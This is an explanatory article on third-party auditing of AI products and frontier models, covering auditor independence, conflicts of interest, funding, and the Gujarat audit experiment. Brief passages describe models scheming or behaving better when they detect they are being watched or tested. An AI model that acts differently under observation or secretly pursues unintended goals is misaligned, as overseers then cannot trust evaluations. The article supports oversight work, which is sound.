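# Third-party AI auditing bodies: independence, quality review and the publication of findings about commercial products

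## What is a third-party AI audit, and who carries one out?

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body (the auditor) examines an AI system, or the company that makes or uses it (the auditee), and reports whether the system or company meets stated requirements (the criteria). Each conclusion the auditor draws from the evidence is a finding. Employers and software vendors have bought audits of hiring tools since at least 2023. Outside scrutiny of the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models is newer and growing fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give an outside team the sort of access an employee has. It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

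The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, which Romans used for official examinations of spoken accounts. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors issue audited financial statements to investors. Shareholders in a large company had no good way to check what its managers told them, so an accountant checked it for them. People who use AI products today have much the same difficulty checking what developers tell them.

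### The parts of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure somebody that the claims are accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. An audit therefore has an auditor, an auditee, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and an intended reader who did not take part in the examination.

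Criteria are the part people most often leave out. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Shea Brown (2026) of BABL AI, an Iowa firm that audits algorithms, points out that an auditor cannot test the claim that a system "is fair" but can test whether it selects people from different demographic groups at rates within a defined tolerance.

Accountants already use Brown's framework. In *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) set rules for "assurance engagements" on anything other than past financial figures. In these engagements, a professional gathers evidence and states a conclusion so that other people can have more confidence in a piece of information. The standard sets out five roles, and one organisation can fill several of them.

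New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) is the public record of a June 2026 audit of AI Interviewer, a tool sold by Eightfold AI. In this tool, a language model questions job applicants by voice and a second model scores the transcript.

| Party in ISAE 3000 | What the party does | In the AI Interviewer audit |
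|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | Eightfold, which makes the tool |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures that thing against the criteria | Eightfold, which ran the bias tests |
| Engaging party | Hires the practitioner | Eightfold |
| Practitioner | Weighs the evidence and gives an independent conclusion | BABL AI |
| Intended users | Rely on the report | Employers who use the tool, job applicants, the city |

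Eightfold holds three of the five roles, which affects what the result means. BABL AI read Eightfold's documents, interviewed employees, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data, but it did not measure the tool's bias itself. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement, in which someone else does the measuring and the practitioner reports whether the result is free of material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring.

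BABL AI wrote its criteria to fit the city's law, and they centre on the impact ratio. To calculate it, Eightfold took the share of candidates in each group who scored at or above the overall median and divided it by the share for the highest-scoring group. The criteria call for an explanation of any ratio below 0.8. In data on 1,645 real applicants, the ratio for women relative to men was 0.990. The calculation excluded another 1,235 applicants who had not given a gender. Eightfold had too little real data on race, so it had language models play 238 candidates for each racial group and signalled race only through the candidate's name. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.963.

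BABL AI passed the tool under every heading. In its letter, it drew special attention to the synthetic interviews. It also listed certification that the tool is "bias-free" as outside its scope. This caution is justified because AI Interviewer transcribes speech, and a name doesn't convey an accent, so the race figures cannot show whether the transcription works less well for some groups. An applicant who saw only the word "pass" would not learn of this limitation.

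The roles can differ under the same law. PwC, the accounting firm, acted as an employer when it engaged an independent entity to audit a hiring tool that it uses, and the audit finished in May 2026. Readers also often get the report from a company other than the auditor. The website of NetApp, a data-storage company, hosts BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covers an older Eightfold product.

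### Work that resembles an audit

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, and it doesn't have to check the model against a standard or a claim. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found that it solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. The tasks were still too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. The evaluation set no requirement that Mythos 5 could pass or fail.

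METR came much closer to an audit in November, because it had claims to verify and a threshold to measure against. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checked claims that Anthropic had published about its own models against a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

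Certification is the award of a certificate for meeting a standard, often after an audit. The meaning of a certificate depends on the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known one for AI, covers how an organisation manages its AI risks, including its policies, documentation and division of responsibility. A company can hold that certificate and still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results, as Brown notes.

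Internal auditors are a company's own staff, so their work is not a third-party audit. It may be excellent, and managers depend on it, but outsiders must rely on the company's account of it. Consulting also falls outside the definition, and the IAASB explicitly excludes it from assurance. A firm that advises a developer on improving its safeguards is not auditing them in that job, whatever other work it does for the developer.

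A journalist might also put a few hundred questions to a chatbot and publish the error rate. The journalist chooses the criteria, and the company neither agrees to the test nor opens its files. Accountants would not call this an audit, but social scientists might, because since the 1950s they have used "audit study" for a field experiment on people who do not know they are in one. Mökander describes the best-known case, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who were not commissioned by any employer, answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback.

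### Commissioned audits and uncommissioned tests

A reader deciding how far to trust a published finding first needs to know whether the company agreed to the work. A commissioned audit takes place under an agreement with the company being audited, usually with access to information that the public does not have. The agreement need not involve a fee. METR, for example, relies on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, but it works with them on agreed terms and uses free tokens (credit for running their models). An uncommissioned product test needs no agreement, because the tester uses the product as any customer can.

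The two kinds of work allow access to different things. Anyone can test the public app or website, which shows the product as people normally use it, with the company's filters and hidden instructions in place. The developer interface, or API, lets a program send thousands of questions under controlled settings, but its safeguards may differ from those in the app. Both give black-box access, meaning that a tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. Deeper access covers the model's internals, which include the weights (the numbers set during training), the computations between question and answer, and sometimes the model's unedited reasoning. The deepest access extends to company records, including incident reports, internal test results and minutes of safety decisions. An auditor who can read these will usually want to interview staff as well.

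Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, the same as ordinary users, and that only a few had more. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Customers could not have done this, because companies sometimes run models internally that they have not released.

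A company that gives an auditor inside access can shape the audit's timing, its scope and what reaches the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers its most recent work inside Anthropic, disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Companies have no such right over a tester who simply bought a subscription.

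Commissioned audits don't always look deeper than tests by outsiders. On its *NYC Bias Audit* page, where it sells audits of hiring tools, BABL AI tells clients that they can just submit their documentation, with no software downloads or platform integration. Such an audit tells readers whether the company's testing was in order. Someone who applied for jobs through the tool two hundred times under different names would learn less about that testing but possibly more about the tool.

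Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that giving an auditor a million documents achieves the same as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Krywko also reports that researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the models were told they were talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when told they were talking to staff of AI laboratories. The effects were small on average, but they give some reason to value tests from an ordinary customer's account alongside those run inside the company.

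### Who does the work

Accounting and consulting firms have the longest experience of assurance and the most staff. The Big Four accounting firms took part in the early audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Consultants are now moving into testing AI models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a programme to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients.

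Specialist algorithm auditors such as BABL AI are much smaller and tend to work on one product and one law at a time.

Model evaluators, many of them nonprofits, focus on the harm the most advanced models could cause. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, works on biological risks.

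Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But the researchers doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or move fast enough to do most of the auditing.

Campaign groups and broadcasters do most of their testing from the outside. The Center for Countering Digital Hate has posed as a teenager to see what ChatGPT would say about self-harm and drugs, and the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union have had journalists grade chatbots' answers to questions about the news. These groups test widely used products and publish the results without going through the company.

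Some organisations with "audit" in their description mainly write rules. ForHumanity drafts audit schemes for AI laws and certifies individual auditors, including BABL AI's lead auditors. AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, develops and argues for standards for auditing the leading AI developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter covers the independence and openness that outsiders working inside AI companies should have.

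### Why people argue about the word

Because so many kinds of body do this work, the word "audit" has come to be used loosely. The British government's case study *BABL AI* classes one line of the firm's work as compliance audit, certification and bias audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, avoids the problem in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) by using "third-party AI assessment" for everything. Mökander worries that without a shared meaning, nobody can easily check a company's claim that its system has passed an audit.

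The deeper disagreement is over whether independent audits are possible before there are agreed criteria for every aspect of a system. Respondents split on this when a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked for public comment. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) also records a fear of "audit-washing", in which a company passes an audit with weak criteria and advertises the result. The fear has some basis. BABL AI itself notes in the Eightfold report that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* finds little agreement even on what the key risks are.

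The opposing view is that criteria get written through audits. Accountants can develop criteria for a particular job without waiting for a recognised body to issue them, provided they satisfy themselves that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Brundage and colleagues add that early habits of access and disclosure shape what later law can realistically demand. Both Brown and Brundage work for organisations with a stake in more auditing, so their optimism should be treated with some caution, but Brown's account of the Digital Services Act audits is candid about the difficulties. The firms coped well with questions of procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But they had almost no criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm built its own tests from the text of the law. The audits went ahead without shared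 tests, so a pass from one firm did not necessarily mean the same as a pass from another.

How much this matters depends on the claim. New York's law specifies how to calculate bias in hiring, so an auditor can apply it now, although the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the law is too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. There is no comparable agreed method for calculating whether a general-purpose model is safe. The NTIA said audits should at least be able to validate a company's claims about its system's performance, limits and controls. METR did roughly that with Anthropic's risk report. An auditor who goes no further is holding the company to a standard the company wrote, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria.

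## What makes an audit body independent?

An audit body is independent when nobody with a stake in the result can steer its judgement. Choosing its own criteria does little to protect an auditor from pressure if reporting bad findings could lose it the job or its access, or reduce the value of shares its staff hold. Removing one of these pressures leaves the others in place. For example, an auditor that takes no money from a company may still depend on it for every document it reads.

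### Where the pressure can come from

The most direct form of control over an auditor is the power to appoint and dismiss it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges has a point, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic does not pay METR, so it has no fee to withhold, but it can end METR's access. Breaking a public promise would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but much less than a legal right would.

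Ownership matters because an auditor's owners may have other business with the auditee. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so independence is harder to judge for a testing business inside a large consulting group. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators is Accenture, which plans to invest heavily in such work alongside Anthropic and whose Faculty business leads the testing. A ban on shareholding would not cover that planned investment. A reader would also want to know how much Accenture could lose if Faculty's findings damaged the partnership.

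An audit body's staff can have ties to the company being audited that the body itself lacks. They may own shares in the company, have worked there, or hope to work there next. A researcher who leaves a private AI company with shares often cannot sell them quickly. Social ties are harder still to regulate, and a register of shareholdings would not show them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

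Auditors who also advise a company can end up assessing their own work, as when a consultant designs a safeguard and then tests it. METR is a less obvious case. Before its recent assessments, it prototyped a way for developers to scale up their safeguards as their models became more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea, and METR now assesses some of those developers. METR did not write the policies as a hired consultant, and in November it was willing to suggest that Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. Still, METR may find it easier to see that a company has broken such a policy than that the whole approach is mistaken.

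An audit body's reliance on the developer for evidence is the hardest form of dependence to remove, because outsiders cannot supply that evidence themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This makes security easier, but it also means the company could access the evaluators' working files. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence. It recommends a written agreement that settles access rights in advance, so that a developer cannot narrow them after a worrying finding.

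The same problem arises between governments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, including who controls the computing power, the data and the models. Its worked example is Kenya's part in a joint exercise to test AI agents. Kenya got access through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access lasts or the terms for renewing it. This matters even if nobody pressured the Kenyan testers, because testers who lose access when an exercise ends cannot repeat a surprising result or check whether the developer has fixed a fault.

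### Two sets of rules

Evaluators have begun to write rules against these pressures. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum released its first standard, AEF-1, which sets out what its title calls "minimum operating conditions". Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the forum's launch event in San Diego and listed speakers from organizations including METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the RAND Corporation. Section 5.6 of *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, discusses many of the same topics in more detail, and the paper cites AEF-1 repeatedly. The table follows the paper's account of the standard, except for the last two rows, which draw on other parts of the paper.

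| Question | AEF-1 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| May payment depend on the result? | No | No, and auditors should move away from direct financial dependence on auditees |
| What about shares, reliance on one client, and consulting? | Independence requirements feature prominently | Lead auditors hold no direct equity in the auditee; no client supplies a material share of revenue; consulting stays strictly apart |
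| What must the auditor disclose about itself? | Potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence | Any financial or advisory tie, with public registers of conflicts |
| Who chooses the methods? | The evaluator | The auditor, who may also widen the scope as issues emerge |
| What must readers learn about the engagement? | Who evaluated, the scope, and any limits on access or publication | Who did the work, when, why and how, plus the level of assurance |

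In section 5.6, Brundage and colleagues state that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but a footnote applies the ban to lead auditors "in particular" and lets others on the team hold shares if they disclose them. They also call for disclosure of indirect holdings, such as units in an index fund that owns the auditee's shares, although they say the field still needs finer rules for such cases. As worded, the ban covers only the company under audit, so someone who owned shares in OpenAI could lead an audit of Anthropic, even though a damaging report on Anthropic might make those shares more valuable.

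Revenue from a client is "material" when it could reasonably appear to threaten the auditor's independence. Accounting rules usually set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that either figure would suit frontier AI, because there are so few companies to audit. A firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. It would need seven such clients to get under 15%, and eleven to get under 10%. The researchers suggest a higher threshold, or auditors who also serve clients outside frontier AI. The second option seems safer, because a firm with other clients could better afford to lose one developer's business, while a higher threshold would permit the dependence the rule is meant to prevent.

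Neither document has the force of law. Twelve of AEF-1's 26 authors also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, and several work for evaluators that the rules would bind. Those who do know where the difficulties are, but also have an interest in rules their employers can meet. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding and detailed "gold standard" to follow.

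### How AVERI and METR are set up

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is an American nonprofit with 501(c)(3) charitable status. Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI, cofounded it in 2025 and sits on its board with Max Henderson and Mike McCormick. AVERI describes itself as a think tank but also plans some pilot audits.

AVERI's money comes from foundations, individuals and companies, and no donor provides a majority. Several donors are current or former employees of frontier AI companies, though none of the current employees is an executive. Other donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business with an interest in better information about AI risk, and Fathom, whose Bri Treece advises AVERI. Five AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered AVERI free credit for using their models. AVERI commendably disclosed all this support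 in its launch announcement, but it did not name the employees there or set out a policy for handling conflicts the support might create.

METR cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Besides donations, it has a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped it negotiate the agreements for its pilot exercise with four developers.

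In the summary of its conflict policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. METR therefore decides which conflicts are acceptable. The policy does lead to candid disclosures, such as the one about friendships and shared offices, but readers still have to trust METR that those ties did not affect the findings.

In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work inside Anthropic now gives people reason to expect both audits and oversight, so its independence matters more than it did when it was mainly developing tests.

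The two bodies differ partly in function. AVERI mostly produces proposals, which readers can judge by their arguments. METR reports on evidence that readers often cannot see, so readers have to trust METR itself much more. They will have to trust AVERI in the same way when it carries out its pilot audits, and donations from employees of the companies it audits will then be harder to defend.

### Grading independence on three axes

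Professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that this doesn't work for audits of AI agents, which use software tools and act with little supervision. Auditors increasingly use their own agents to examine these systems. An accounting firm could have no financial ties to its client and still run its checks on the same language model the client uses, with the same blind spots.

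One proposal is to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three separate axes. The "principal" axis concerns who controls the auditor. The "substrate" axis concerns the technical parts that the auditor's AI shares with the auditee's, including the underlying model, safeguards and tools. The "evidence" axis concerns who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
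|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the agent cannot secretly edit but the operator or provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
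| 3 | An outside party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared learned component, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware, so that fabrication at the source also shows |

Shared parts matter because they make two reviewers fail on the same faults. Let pA be the probability that the auditee misses a fault, pB the probability that the auditor misses it, and ρ (rho) the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is:

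pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

Suppose the auditee and the auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 8%, and the total rises to 12%. If ρ is 1, both miss the same 20% and the auditor adds nothing. So of the 20 faults in every hundred that the auditee misses, an auditor with uncorrelated misses catches 16, while an equally skilled auditor with a correlation of 0.5 catches only eight.

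Auditors of the same kind tend to miss the same problems, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent ones. A group of n auditors whose misses have a pairwise correlation of ρ is equivalent to n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, that number never reaches two, however large the group. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, not auditing, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that buying a model from another vendor is not enough to make an auditor's errors independent.

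Even removing every shared part does not eliminate the correlation between failures. The paper cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, each written separately to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Some problems are hard for everybody, so a human reviewer who shares no software with an AI agent may still get the same awkward invoice wrong.

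An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any axis, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to compromise only one. A captured auditor will sign anything, one who shares the auditee's blind spots will miss what the auditee missed, and false records will mislead even an honest expert.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to a hypothetical agent that matches orders to invoices. In one set-up, the company's internal audit team checks the agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The grade is 0, and their model gives a 5.9% chance that the audit will find and report a duplicate invoice that the first agent missed. In another, an outside firm uses a different vendor's model, fixed matching rules and tamper-evident records. The grade is 2 and the chance is 90%. The researchers calculated these percentages from assumed values, including a 60% chance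 that an internal team reports what it finds. The percentages show how their model behaves but don't measure how well real audits perform.

The lowest-grade rule also discards information. An outside firm that uses the auditee's own model family but has witnessed logs gets a 0, the same as an agent that reviews itself. Yet in the paper's calculation, the firm has a 90% chance of reporting that an operator had altered the log, while the self-reviewing agent has no chance. The rule assumes that a 2 for evidence is worth the same as a 2 for control, and the paper concedes that its scales do not guarantee this. Publishing all three grades would serve readers better than publishing only the lowest.

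The scheme is useful but hard to apply to METR's work at Anthropic. METR fits neither of the top two grades for control, because Anthropic does not pay it and no outside party has given it enforceable access. Records that Anthropic keeps on its own systems would score at most 1 for evidence unless a witness or protected hardware verified them. The substrate grade would depend on METR's tools. METR uses free tokens from AI companies, so it would help to know whether it ever relies on a company's model to examine that same model. METR's donor rules do not cover this.

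High grades do not make an audit thorough, either, because an authentic record can still be incomplete. The paper describes a monitoring system that stopped reading some web pages at a fixed size limit, so even a perfectly secure record of such a page covered only the beginning. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

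### Can an outsider know enough?

Strict separation from AI companies can deprive an audit body of expertise. Auditors of frontier models have to know how tests go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well only in response to signs that its developers are training or watching it. Many of the people who know this learned it at AI companies and still hold shares in them. If the rules exclude them all, the remaining auditors may be free of conflicts but unable to tell a hard test from an easy one. The company would then have little need to pressure them, because it could out-argue them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's new access, saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

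Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that excluding every expert who holds equity could leave too few qualified auditors, and they propose several ways to involve such experts safely.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The audit keeps the expertise of evaluators who have conflicts, and readers can discount a finding if they wish. But readers can't know how much to discount it. If they learn that an evaluator has friends at the audited company, they can't tell whether the friendship softened the wording of the report, and the evaluator may not know either.

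Recusal goes further by keeping a conflicted person out of the decisions where the conflict matters. Under the paper's version, a recent employee of a frontier company would not lead an audit but could do a specific technical job as a subcontractor. However, the lead auditor might lead in name only while the subcontractor does all the real work. The researchers answer that this could happen under any rules, and that lead auditors should perhaps have to sign their findings. They cite research on British financial audits that found a signature requirement improved results.

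Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. The rule should apply in both directions, since an auditor who hopes to work for the company next year has as much reason to be lenient as one who left it last year. Section 5.6 doesn't specify how long the wait should be. A long wait weakens old loyalties, but it also makes auditing a less attractive career and leaves people's knowledge out of date in a field where models change within months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds rotation, which moves evaluators on before they grow too familiar with one company, though each new team must then learn the company's systems from scratch.

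The shortage need not be permanent. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who have many of the technical skills and may welcome the extra income, and bringing in specialists from fields such as security testing.

The objection is therefore an argument against banning industry experts from audits entirely, but not against barring them from leading audits. A former employee can explain how a company trains its models without deciding whether those models pass. This separation is difficult when the technical judgement is nearly the same as the verdict, such as whether a test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability. A lead auditor who cannot answer that alone will have to rely on the specialist, so it would be worth paying a second specialist, with no ties to the company, to check the answer separately.

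## Does it matter who pays the auditor?

A second specialist adds little protection if the company under audit also chooses and pays that specialist. An auditor who reports something unwelcome may lose the next contract to a more agreeable rival. Auditors know this, so they may favour the company, even without lying, by choosing easier tests or milder wording.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives credit ratings as an example of what can go wrong when companies pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

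### How AI audit bodies get their money

Companies choose and pay their auditors in only part of the AI field. Firms such as BABL AI get their income from client fees, but according to Brundage and colleagues, the organisations that assess frontier models rely on a mix of philanthropy and company payments.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic as both a supplier and a customer. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum said in its open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they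 evaluate, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

Philanthropic funding avoids client fees but creates ties to donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the critic Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluators grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and has given heavily to work on AI risk. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the forum's standard, AEF-1, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This is evidence of ties, but it doesn't show that evaluators softened their findings. Donors who worry about AI catastrophes might also prefer alarming results to reassuring ones.

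Governments pay for some of the auditing. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute, which also supports METR, at £66 million. State-funded testers don't need to please a developer, but a minister can cut their budget or steer them towards the risks the government cares about.

Free access to models is the hardest benefit to classify. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's head, has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing as one example the free access that AI companies provide for evaluations and research. At the time, METR was also open to donations from some AI company employees, which it now refuses. Access can raise the same concern about independence as a fee. Brundage and colleagues think that the fear of losing access puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid damaging findings. Removing the fee therefore reduces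 the concern about a particular auditor but does not eliminate it.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors' findings depend on who chooses and pays them comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 it has required its more polluting plants to send the regulator a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its auditor, who was supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an audit of a textile plant, the most common type, should have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

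*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

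In the second year, the researchers also based auditors' pay on accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading and divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They then averaged these results to score each auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

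Near the end of that year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some misreporting continued under the new rules, since 39% of the particle readings auditors reported were in the narrow band, against 14% of the repeat readings.

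Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Honest audits probably changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator seldom threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities when a reading was just over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit.

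### What the experiment can separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and a higher fee together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme or from firms having more money.

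The evidence on two parts of the package is weaker. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, but every auditor in the scheme started getting them at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their clients had recently had a repeat visit, which suggests that these checks had an effect of their own.

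The study is therefore less conclusive about payment than people might assume. Duflo and colleagues argue that a central fund would not have worked alone, because plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor, and that random assignment would have failed if the fee had not covered the cost of the work. When Gujarat reformed its whole system in 2015, plants still paid for their audits, but the price was fixed and software assigned the auditors at random. The new guidelines also required a second check of auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The state seems to have decided that who chose the auditor mattered more than who paid.

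Frontier AI lacks much of what made the Gujarat experiment possible. Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas few organisations can test the most advanced models, and those that can often specialise in one kind of risk. Repeating an auditor's reading as a check requires an agreed measurement, and nobody has set a legal limit for how deceptive a model may be. The developer may also have changed the model by the time a second team arrives, and that team would need the developer's permission to look inside. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes a lot of work.

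The design would suit bias audits of hiring tools much better. New York's law specifies the calculation, so a city agency could assign auditors at random and pay someone to recalculate a sample of the auditors' figures from the same data.

### An undisclosed sponsor

When a financial tie can't be removed, the usual remedy is to disclose it. A contract can interfere with disclosure, as it did with FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The research nonprofit Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 25%. Other leading models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

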